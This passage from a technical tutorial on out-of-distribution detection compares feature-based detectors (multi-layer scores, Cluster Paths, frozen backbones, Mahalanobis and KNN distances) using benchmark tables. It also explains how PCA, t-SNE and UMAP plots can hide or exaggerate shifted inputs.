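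The predicted class may be wrong, especially when there are many similar classes. A third version therefore computes the score for every class and averages the scores, weighting each by the classifier's probability for that class.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also varied the number of convolutional layers. The table gives the AUROC on OpenOOD's test sets in per cent:

| Layers used | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
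| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penultimate only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| With the last convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| With the last two | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| With the last three | 95.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| With the last four | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

For CIFAR-100, adding four layers raised the far-OOD figure by 6.4 percentage points and lowered the near-OOD figure by 3.4. Earlier layers pick up the unusual textures and contrast of far-OOD images, but for near-OOD images they mostly add noise. The added layers may also cause more false alarms on harmlessly blurred images of known classes. OpenOOD's standard tests would not measure this because they include no corrupted images of known classes.

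With the last two layers, the detector scored 94.5% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, compared with 93.0% for the KNN distance, and the two tied on near-OOD images. For ImageNet, the probability-weighted version scored 95.1% on far-OOD and 78.6% on near-OOD images, compared with 85.2% and 76.0% for MSP. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations before it computes class scores, did better still, at 96.5% and 81.4%.

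### Rare paths through the layers

Cluster Paths, the method of Kroeger and Bindschaedler, also uses several layers but tracks the combination of clusters that an image falls into. At each layer, it reduces the activations to six numbers: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and overall length. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to these summaries. An image that falls into cluster 2 at the first layer, 5 at the second and 1 at the third has the path 2→5→1.

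The detector counts how often each path occurs among the training images. If a new image fits a layer's clusters too poorly, the detector records −1 for that layer instead of a cluster number. The detector flags the image if its complete path is rarer than a set threshold. It could therefore flag an image that looks ordinary at every layer if few training images share that combination of clusters.

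Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested this method on three small convolutional networks, using their last, fully connected layers. Averaged over seven outlier sets, the AUROC was 97% for each of the three training sets (celebrity faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10). The FPR95 was 6 to 7% for all three. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for MSP was 72%.

These averages need some caution. One of the seven outlier sets, a collection of random web images, also supplied the examples used to choose the number of clusters. Two others are pure noise. For CIFAR-10, the outliers also included STL-10, a photograph collection that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. To average 97% over seven sets, the detector must have had an AUROC of at least 75% on STL-10, which means it rated many pictures of known classes as abnormal, presumably because of their appearance. That counts as success only if the goal is to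 detect any change.

Harmless changes to an input can also alter its path. In a network that classifies hair colour, shifting the pictures by up to 5% and rescaling them by up to 10% left only 78% of the cluster assignments unchanged, though accuracy was still 92%. The test used a version of the method with simpler clusters.

Larger networks may pose a further difficulty. In the vision transformer, four layers produced 28,712 paths, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images. The remaining paths each held about 0.002% of the images on average, so a rarity threshold could easily flag many ordinary images that followed them. Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not test the detector on this network.

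### A task-trained classifier or a general backbone

A developer can take the features from a general pretrained backbone instead of the classifier that the detector protects. The backbone is a network already trained on a large and varied collection of images, and the developer can leave its weights frozen.

Yang, Kar and colleagues compared the two options on eight narrow datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and yoga poses. They withheld about a third of the classes in each and used them as new classes from the same domain. For the other test, they used images from different domains, such as digits and scenery. The general backbone was a small version of DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels. With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was:

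| Network | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, trained on the task | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| DINOv2, further trained on the task | 91.4% | 72.7% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 99.6% | 62.3% |

With tissue samples, for example, the frozen backbone was almost perfect at detecting pictures of anything else, but worse than the task-trained networks at detecting a new type of tissue. Further training on the task made it better at detecting new types and worse at detecting unrelated pictures, as the account of feature collapse predicts.

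The contrast is clearer in the false positive rates, which Yang, Kar and colleagues calculate with OOD as the positive class. When the OOD images came from other domains, the frozen backbone wrongly flagged 1.1% of ID images and the ResNet 25.6%. When they came from new classes in the same domain, the rates were 81.2% and 70.1%, too high for either detector to be of much use.

General backbones do much better on everyday objects, particularly when they are large. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They treated the whole training set as one cluster with mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes its spread in every direction, and scored each image by

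(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, so the method needs no class labels. The AUROC rose with the size of the backbone on all three near-OOD tests:

| ID and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |

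For the CIFAR tests, Barkley and colleagues reduced every image to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging it again, so that differences in resolution could not reveal the outliers. A larger backbone did not always improve detection. When the outliers were images of house numbers, the figure for CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% with the small backbone to 98.3% with the large one.

For the 200 ImageNet classes, Yahiaoui and colleagues list an average near-OOD AUROC of 61.9% for a task-trained ResNet-18 with the Mahalanobis distance and 83.3% for the same network with MSP. The large DINOv3 averaged 88.7%, but the small one averaged 70.7%, below the ResNet-18 with MSP, so a general backbone is not always the better choice.

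Yang, Kar and colleagues used a small backbone, which may partly explain the poor result on new tissue types. The type of image probably matters too, since learning from varied photographs should help a network separate kinds of animal more than kinds of kidney cell. The ICONIC-444 paper also warns that a pretrained model may have been trained on images much like the test outliers. For a specialised task, a developer should therefore withhold some classes and compare both networks on them.

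A strong backbone also makes the choice of detector less important. Barkley and colleagues compared their single-cluster distance with a method that trains a second network on the features. On the 200 ImageNet classes, the average gap between the two fell from 9.3 percentage points with the small backbone to 0.5 with the large one.

### Features from language models

The same distance works on text. Barkley and colleagues ran each text through a frozen language model, averaged the features of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured the distance from a single cluster. They compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with three sizes of Qwen3, a family released in 2025. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network:

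| Test | BERT | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | 79.1% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| SST | 96.5% | 93.9% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

CLINC150 consists of requests to a digital assistant, and the OOD examples are requests that the assistant was not built to handle. These are new in content but similar in style to the ID requests. The newer and larger models did better on this dataset. In the SST test, the ID texts are film reviews and the OOD texts come from other collections, so style can also help identify them. BERT already reached 96.5% on this test, and none of the larger models improved on it.

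## Plotting features in two dimensions

After extracting the features, a developer can plot them to see whether they form clusters. ResNet-18 represents each image with 512 numbers, which the developer must reduce to two for a flat plot. Most researchers do this with principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. All three lose information, and each can make a shifted input look normal.

### Principal component analysis

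PCA, which dates back to Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933), finds the directions in which the data vary most:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every image's features h.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the features.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions v that satisfy Σv = λv. The number λ is the variance of the data along v.
4. Take the two directions with the largest variances, v₁ and v₂, and plot each image at the point (v₁ · (h − μ), v₂ · (h − μ)).

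A PCA plot is like a shadow of the cloud of points, cast from the angle that spreads it out most. Projection can bring points closer together but never move them farther apart, so two images are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot. Images that look close in the plot may be far apart in the full space.

PCA has no perplexity or number of neighbours to set, and the exact calculation doesn't depend on a random seed. The developer should still check what share of the total variance the two directions capture. In the examples in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), this share was about 49% for two sets of cell measurements, 6.6% for paragraphs from Wikipedia and 5.8% for human genomes. In the genome plot, one group of people overlapped with others but stood apart on the third component.

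### A shifted input in the centre of the plot

A PCA plot can miss shifted inputs even when it captures a very high share of the variance. Suppose the ID features are centred at the origin and have standard deviations of 2, 2 and 0.1 along three axes, so that they form a thin pancake. A shifted input lies at (0, 0, 1), just above the pancake's centre.

The variances are 4, 4 and 0.01, so PCA keeps the first two axes, which hold 8/8.01 or 99.9% of the total. It plots the shifted input at (0, 0), in the very centre of the cloud. But the input lies 1/0.1 = 10 standard deviations away on the third axis, where ID features hardly vary. Its Mahalanobis distance from the centre is

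√(0²/4 + 0²/4 + 1²/0.01) = 10

Ordinary distance would not detect the input either, because it is only 1 unit from the mean. If the ID features follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 88% of them are further away.

Fitting PCA to the shifted inputs as well may not help. If half the data had the same spread as the ID features but sat 1 unit higher on the third axis, the variance on that axis would rise only to 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and PCA would still drop it. A plot of the first axis against the third would show the shift, so plotting some of the components that PCA ranks low can be useful.

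### t-SNE

PCA keeps large-scale spread, whereas t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. It was introduced by van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It works as follows:

1. For each image i, turn the distances to all other images into probabilities that fall off with distance:

   P(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

2. Choose each width σ_i so that the probabilities have a set perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. If 30 neighbours shared the probability equally, the perplexity would be 30.
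3. Average the two directions to get one affinity per pair, P_ij = (P(j|i) + P(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of images.
4. Place the images on a plane at positions y_i and compute affinities there with a formula that falls off more slowly:

   Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

5. Move the points step by step to reduce the mismatch, Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij).

The mismatch is large when two close neighbours (high P) end up far apart on the plane (low Q). Separating two images that were not neighbours adds almost nothing to the mismatch, however far apart they originally were. The procedure therefore does not tie the gap between two clusters on the plane to their real distance.

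Perplexity is the setting that changes a t-SNE plot most. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) sampled 500 points from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clusters that were not in the data. At 30, the points were spread fairly evenly. The usual range is 5 to 50, although larger datasets may need more.

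The random seed matters because it sets where the points start, and different starting positions can lead to different final arrangements. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted a knotted loop five times at perplexity 2, three of the plots showed breaks that the loop doesn't have. Five runs at perplexity 50 looked the same apart from rotations and reflections.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville presented a related method in *UMAP* (2018), short for Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection. It starts from a network of links between neighbours:

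1. Link each image to its k nearest neighbours, where k is a setting.
2. Give each link the weight exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i). Here d_ij is the distance from image i to neighbour j, and ρ_i is the distance to its nearest neighbour. The scale σ_i makes the weights of each image add up to log₂ k.
3. Where the two directions of a link have weights a and b, combine them into a + b − ab.
4. Place the images on a plane, then repeatedly pull linked images together and push randomly chosen pairs apart.

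Increasing k brings out broader structure and less fine detail. The minimum distance setting limits how tightly the points can pack. The seed affects the random choices. According to *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, each run may give a slightly different plot, and the orientation of the groups has no meaning.

UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look tighter and further apart. De Bodt and colleagues explain that this stronger attraction accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. On their four datasets, t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and a method that directly preserves distances did best on large-scale structure.

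### Gaps and cluster sizes

Both t-SNE and UMAP adjust their scale to the surroundings of each point, which evens out dense and sparse regions. Wattenberg and colleagues gave t-SNE two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and it plotted them at about the same size. A developer who sees equally compact dog and cat clusters therefore can't conclude that the features of dogs and cats vary equally. A variant of UMAP called densMAP represents density better.

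Gaps between clusters are just as unreliable. In another test by Wattenberg and colleagues, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this difference well, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference well.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters even when its settings are well chosen. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the formula for P(j|i) by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels, so the plot stays the same. Suppose that images of the same class are 1 unit apart and images of different classes are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 91 gives 92 and 100, or distances of about 9.6 and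 10. The classes are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same two clusters.

The proof allows up to n − 1 dimensions for n points, so it does not cover every set of 512 features. Still, independent noise in many features has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. This can be useful when the noise hides real classes. It also means that clusters that look neat in a plot may be too weakly separated in the original features for a distance-based detector.

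A t-SNE plot can make overlapping groups look separate. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) took two overlapping clouds of points and moved an extra point in a straight line from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. Ambiguous images may therefore appear to belong firmly to one class.

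### Where shifted inputs land

t-SNE and UMAP may not plot an input far from every cluster, even when its features are far from all ID features. In t-SNE, the probabilities P(j|i) add up to one for every image, so even an image with no close neighbours must have a substantial affinity to something. t-SNE moves it towards whatever is least distant. In UMAP, the link from an image to its nearest neighbour has a weight of 1 regardless of the distance.

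In the pancake example, the shifted input's height adds almost exactly 1 to its squared distance from every ID point. That constant cancels when t-SNE normalizes the input's probabilities P(j|i), so they are nearly the same as those of a point in the middle of the pancake. The probabilities in the other direction, P(i|j), are lower, but t-SNE is still likely to place the input among the central points, which would hide the shift.

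Bergam and colleagues also proved a limit on how isolated a point can look in a t-SNE plot. For a large dataset, the gap between an outlier and the remaining points cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the remaining group, however extreme the outlier. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, and t-SNE at the edges.

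Liu and colleagues found the same problem with image features. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made a t-SNE plot of its test images together with photographs of textures. Some textures appeared inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. In the original features, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so they were less typical of the classes than they looked in the plot. Liu and colleagues then measured how far each point would jump in the plot if its features changed moderately. This score identified the misplaced textures with an average AUROC of 75% across three clusters.

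The number of shifted inputs also affects where they appear in the plot. If a developer plots 500 foggy dog images with the ID images, the foggy ones can be one another's neighbours and may form an island. If the developer plots only one of them with the ID images, all its neighbours are ID images, so it will probably appear among them, even though its features are the same. A detector in use often receives shifted inputs one at a time, so an island in the plot does not mean that the detector would flag each of them.

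A developer can fit PCA to ID features and apply the resulting formula to any new image, but standard t-SNE and UMAP only produce positions for the images they were given. One solution is to freeze the existing plot and find the best position for each new point, as Liu and colleagues do in their analysis. Each new point is then placed only in relation to the ID images, so even 500 foggy dogs would have no affinities to one another. Another solution is to train a neural network to predict positions. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) describe such a version of UMAP in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*. The network has to extrapolate when features are unfamiliar, so the position it predicts for a shifted input is a guess.

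Plotting everything together is also risky, because the added images can rearrange the ID clusters. Bergam and colleagues put a single point midway between two clusters of 200 points in 2,000 dimensions. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the other points, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. They chose the position deliberately, but corrupted images whose features move towards the overall mean could have a similar effect.

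### A disagreement about outliers

Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is "the wrong tool" for detecting outliers. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, rate both t-SNE and UMAP above PCA for this task, citing a study in which people read plots made with each method.

The two papers mean somewhat different things by an outlier. For Jeon and colleagues, the task includes deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, often to check a doubtful label. t-SNE can show that a cat has been wrongly labelled "dog" because the cat has plenty of close neighbours among the other cats. Bergam and colleagues consider points that are far from everything else, which is closer to what an OOD detector must find, so their warning should matter more for OOD detection.

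Jeon and colleagues agree that t-SNE and UMAP are poor guides to distances between clusters, density and class separation. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that researchers often used the methods to judge these properties. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost none reported settings or seeds. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) criticises the wide use of PCA for finding clusters, a task for which t-SNE and UMAP are better suited.

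### A procedure for honest plots

The following steps guard against most of these errors:

1. Take equal numbers of test images from each group, such as 500 each of sharp dogs, blurred dogs, sharp foxes and blurred foxes, plus 500 sharp cats. With only 50 foxes and a perplexity of 100, every fox would need neighbours from other groups.
2. Fit PCA to the clean ID features and project the other groups onto the same axes. Report the share of variance, and plot some later components too.
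3. Run t-SNE or UMAP with at least three perplexities or numbers of neighbours, and five seeds for each. Make one set of plots with the ID images alone and another with all the groups.
4. Repeat with a fresh sample of images. Many programs start from the PCA layout, which makes runs with different seeds look alike even if another sample would give a different picture.
5. Use separate colours for corrupted images and new classes. If both are simply "OOD", the plot cannot show whether a distant group differs in content or in appearance. Draw the points in random order so that no group hides another.
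6. Turn every visual impression into a statement about distances, and test it on the full set of features.
7. Publish the settings, the seeds and the number of images, and show a typical run instead of the prettiest one.

The sixth step matters most. For the cat–dog classifier, the checks could be:

| Impression from the plot | Check in all 512 dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Blurred dogs lie among the cats | Find the 20 nearest clean ID images to each blurred dog and count the cats |
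| Foxes form their own cluster | Compare each fox's distance to the nearest other fox with its distance to the nearest ID image |
| Foxes are further from the dogs than blurred dogs are | Compare their Mahalanobis distances from the dog centroid |
| Cats are more varied than dogs | Compare the average distance of each class from its own centroid |

Numerical measures such as the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, should also use the original features, because t-SNE plots exaggerate the separation between clusters. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) sets a good example by using its plots only qualitatively and basing its comparison on AUROC.

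The plot should also be made from the kind of data the detector will be used on, because a tidy plot of digits reveals little about detection on photographs. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, show compact t-SNE clusters for handwritten digits. With the Mahalanobis distance, their digit network had an FPR95 below 1% on all five outlier sets, while the FPR95 of their CIFAR-10 network ranged from 12 to 95%. These figures cover only the outliers that each network had failed to put in a special reject class.

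### What plots are good for

Some critics would keep such plots out of published work. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP powerful for exploring data but warns that people who don't understand it can easily misread the results. De Bodt and colleagues defend two-dimensional plots as a way to notice things nobody thought to look for. They have found such plots useful for spotting wrong labels, duplicates and differences caused by how the data were collected.

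A developer can use plots of image features in the same way. A point coloured as a cat among the dogs may have the wrong label, and opening the image will usually show whether it does. A tight cluster of points may be copies of one photograph. A small, separate group of dogs may be pictures taken in snow or with one particular camera. In the genome data that de Bodt and colleagues plotted, t-SNE produced clusters of just a few people, who were parents and their children.

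Plots can also suggest hypotheses, for example that fog moves the features of dog photographs towards those of cats. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends testing such findings by experiment rather than taking them at face value. The developer could add fog to dog photographs that were not in the plot and measure whether their features move closer to the cat centroid in the full 512-dimensional space.

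## Fitting clusters, scoring inputs and setting a threshold

If the features form clusters, the developer can build a detector from them in five steps:

1. Extract the features of the ID training images. Hold back some other ID images for step 5.
2. Divide the training features into clusters, either by class label or with a clustering algorithm.
3. Compute the centroid μ_c of each cluster c and the covariance matrix Σ of the features around their centroids.
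4. Measure the distance from a new input's features to each cluster, and keep the smallest.
5. Flag the input if that distance exceeds a threshold chosen on the held-back ID images.

Papers often use the negative of the distance as the score S(x). KNN distance skips steps 2 and 3 because it compares the input with individual training images.

### Forming the clusters

A developer with a labelled training set can treat each class as a cluster. This is usually a good start because training has already drawn the features of each class's images together. If a class contains distinct groups, such as black cats and white cats, the developer can look for smaller clusters within it.

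Without labels, a common choice is k-means:

1. Choose a number of clusters and a starting centroid for each.
2. Assign every image to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of its images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The result of k-means depends on the starting centroids, so developers usually run it several times and keep the run with the smallest total squared distance between images and their centroids. K-means suits round clusters of similar width and may split a long, thin cluster in two.

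A Gaussian mixture allows clusters of different shapes. It models the density of the features as

p(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is a bell-shaped (normal) density with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and π_c is the cluster's share of the images. Fitting alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that image i belongs to cluster c:

r_ic = π_c N(z_i; μ_c, Σ_c) / Σ_l π_l N(z_i; μ_l, Σ_l)

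The second step recomputes each cluster's share, mean and covariance, weighting each image by its probability of belonging to that cluster. An image halfway between two similar clusters counts half towards each, whereas k-means assigns it entirely to one.

A mixture needs a lot of data because each cluster has its own covariance matrix, which contains 131,328 distinct numbers for 512 features. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that mixtures have worked as detectors on small datasets with specially trained networks, but that attempts to add them to existing ImageNet classifiers had not succeeded.

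### Four distance scores

| Score | Distance for features z | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | min_c ‖z − μ_c‖ | Clusters are round and equally wide |
| Cosine | min_c [1 − z · μ_c / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖)] | Only the direction of the features matters, not their length |
| Mahalanobis, squared | min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | Clusters are bell-shaped and all have the same spread |
| KNN | ‖z − z_(k)‖, where z_(k) is the k-th closest training example | Training examples are dense wherever normal inputs fall |

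Once the developer scales all feature vectors to unit length, cosine and Euclidean distance rank an input's neighbours in the same order, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 u · v for any two unit vectors u and v.

The KNN distance makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It is the radius of a ball around the input that just reaches the k-th closest training example. The ball contains k of the n training examples, so the density there is roughly k / (n × volume of the ball). A shorter distance means a smaller ball and therefore a higher density.

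### A worked example

Suppose that a network has only two features. The dog centroid lies at (0, 0) and the cat centroid at (6, 0). Both clusters have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and the two features are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a point (x, y) to a centroid at (a, 0) is then

(x − a)² / 1 + y² / 0.25

Here are three new inputs, with a cut-off of 5.99:

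| Input | Nearest centroid, Euclidean | Dogs, squared Mahalanobis | Cats, squared Mahalanobis | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 16 | Accept |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 52 | Flag |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 9 | Flag |

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same Euclidean distance from the dog centroid, so no threshold on that distance can accept one and flag the other. The Mahalanobis distance separates them because (2, 0) is two standard deviations from the centroid and (0, 2) is four, along an axis where dogs vary little. The midpoint (3, 0) is three standard deviations from both clusters.

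Cosine distance would not flag the midpoint, (3, 0), as out-of-distribution. The midpoint lies in the same direction from the origin as the cat centroid, so its cosine distance to that centroid is zero, a perfect match. Cosine distance to the dog centroid is undefined, because that centroid is at the origin and has no direction.

The cut-off is 5.99 because 95% of points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution have a squared Mahalanobis distance below that value. For 512 features, the cut-off would be about 566. Real features rarely follow a normal distribution closely enough for these theoretical cut-offs to be reliable, so the developer should use held-back images to set the threshold.

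### Mahalanobis distance for trained classifiers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version with one centroid per class and one shared covariance. They justified it with a link to the softmax classifier. If each class is normally distributed with the same covariance, the log-density of class c is, apart from a constant,

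−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is linear in z, like the logits of a network's final layer. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be normally distributed around their class means. This is only suggestive, because other distributions can lead to the same formula. As a check, they classified test images by the nearest centroid in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of the softmax classifier.

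The cancelled term also explains why MSP can miss inputs that a distance detects. In the worked example, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 18 − 6x, whatever y is. The classifier therefore assigns the accepted point (2, 0) a 99.75% probability of being a dog. It assigns (0, 2) an even higher probability, 99.999998%, although that point has the largest Mahalanobis distance of the three.

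Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One slightly changes each image in the direction that brings its features closer to the nearest class, which in their experiments helped to separate ID from OOD images. The other combines distances from several layers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
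| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With changed images | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The refinements account for most of the improvement, but the team tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets. When the team instead used CIFAR-10 images and versions of them altered to fool the classifier, the full detector's FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. The higher rate is still much better than MSP's, and it is closer to what a developer without examples of the outliers could expect.

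### Clusters without labels

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) showed in *SSD* that the Mahalanobis distance does not need class labels. They trained a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. They then grouped the features with k-means and computed a mean and covariance for each cluster.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the network trained without labels had an AUROC of 90.6%, the same as a network trained with labels. With the datasets swapped, its AUROC was 69.6%, compared with 55.3% for the labelled network. Labels therefore don't always improve detection, perhaps because training without them causes less feature collapse.

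More clusters raised the AUROC in the first three blocks of the network but lowered it in the last block. Because the last block gave the best detection, Sehwag and colleagues used a single cluster for their main results.

### Nearest neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training image, without fitting clusters. The distance is measured between penultimate features scaled to unit length. A statistical test had shown that the features of each class were not normally distributed, which violates an assumption of the Mahalanobis distance.

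On a CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 averaged 29.2% for KNN and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the results differed widely between test sets. The Mahalanobis detector did much better than KNN on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and much worse on scenery from Places (83.5% against 47.8%).

The gap was wider on an ImageNet classifier, where KNN had an FPR95 of 54.7%, MSP 67.0% and the Mahalanobis distance 87.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that assuming a normal distribution for each class becomes less realistic as the number of classes and the variety of images grow.

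In a separate ImageNet experiment, scaling features to unit length lowered the FPR95 of KNN by 61 percentage points. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, so without scaling, the features of even two ID images can be far apart.

The best k depends on how many training images the detector stores. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, the best k fell to 10, and the FPR95 barely changed, at 54.3%. Keeping fewer features also saves memory, because the full set holds 2,048 features for each of over a million images, or more than two billion numbers. The Mahalanobis distance needs about six million numbers for its 1,000 centroids and one covariance matrix.

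### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem by splitting the squared distance into a sum over directions:

Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

Here l_d is the input's offset from the centroid along direction d, and λ_d is the variance of the ID features along it. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the OOD images were farther from the centroid than ID images only along the 120 directions with the largest variances. Along the other directions, the distances were about the same for both. Those directions added a large amount to every score, which obscured the difference.

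Ren and colleagues therefore subtract the distance to a single cluster fitted to all the training data, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0:

RMD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

The score is the smallest of these values over the classes. Along directions where the classes do not differ, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. The AUROC improved on all three tests of networks trained from scratch:

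| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomic sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

On the images, however, the relative distance beat MSP by less than one percentage point. It also scored lower than the plain distance, 93.1% against 94.4%, for a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

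The relative distance was more stable during training. In the genomics network, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% at step 50,000 to 53.1% at step 500,000, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with the accuracy. A developer using the plain distance therefore cannot assume that the most accurate version of a network is also the best detector.

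The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. In the worked example, a single cluster fitted to equal numbers of dogs and cats has its mean at (3, 0) and variances of 10 and 0.25. The relative distances are 3.9 for (2, 0), 9 for (3, 0) and −0.9 for (0, 2). The plain distance flagged (0, 2) most strongly, but it now looks the most normal because dogs and cats do not differ along the second axis. This suits a detector for new classes if that axis reflects, say, brightness, but it would be a serious flaw in a detector meant to find any change.

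*WDiscOOD*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, instead adds evidence from the directions that the classes share. It splits the features into a part that separates the classes and a remainder. Its score combines the distance to the nearest class in the first part with the distance to the overall mean in the second. On ImageNet, this score had the best average over six outlier sets among the methods compared, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Shared directions can therefore help with some outliers, even though they hurt in the CIFAR tests.

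Variance alone is not enough to predict which directions will help. Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions with the largest variances were the worst at separating CIFAR-10, the ID data, from CIFAR-100, the OOD data. Ren and colleagues found the opposite with the datasets swapped. The two studies also used different networks, and Sehwag and colleagues measured variance over all the data rather than around each class mean.

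### Scaling features to unit length

How well the Mahalanobis distance works also varies greatly between networks. Two ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein tested, a SwinV2 and a ViT, had similar accuracies of 87.1% and 84.5%. On NINCO, the cleaned set of new classes, the FPR95 was 58.2% for the SwinV2 and 31.3% for the ViT.

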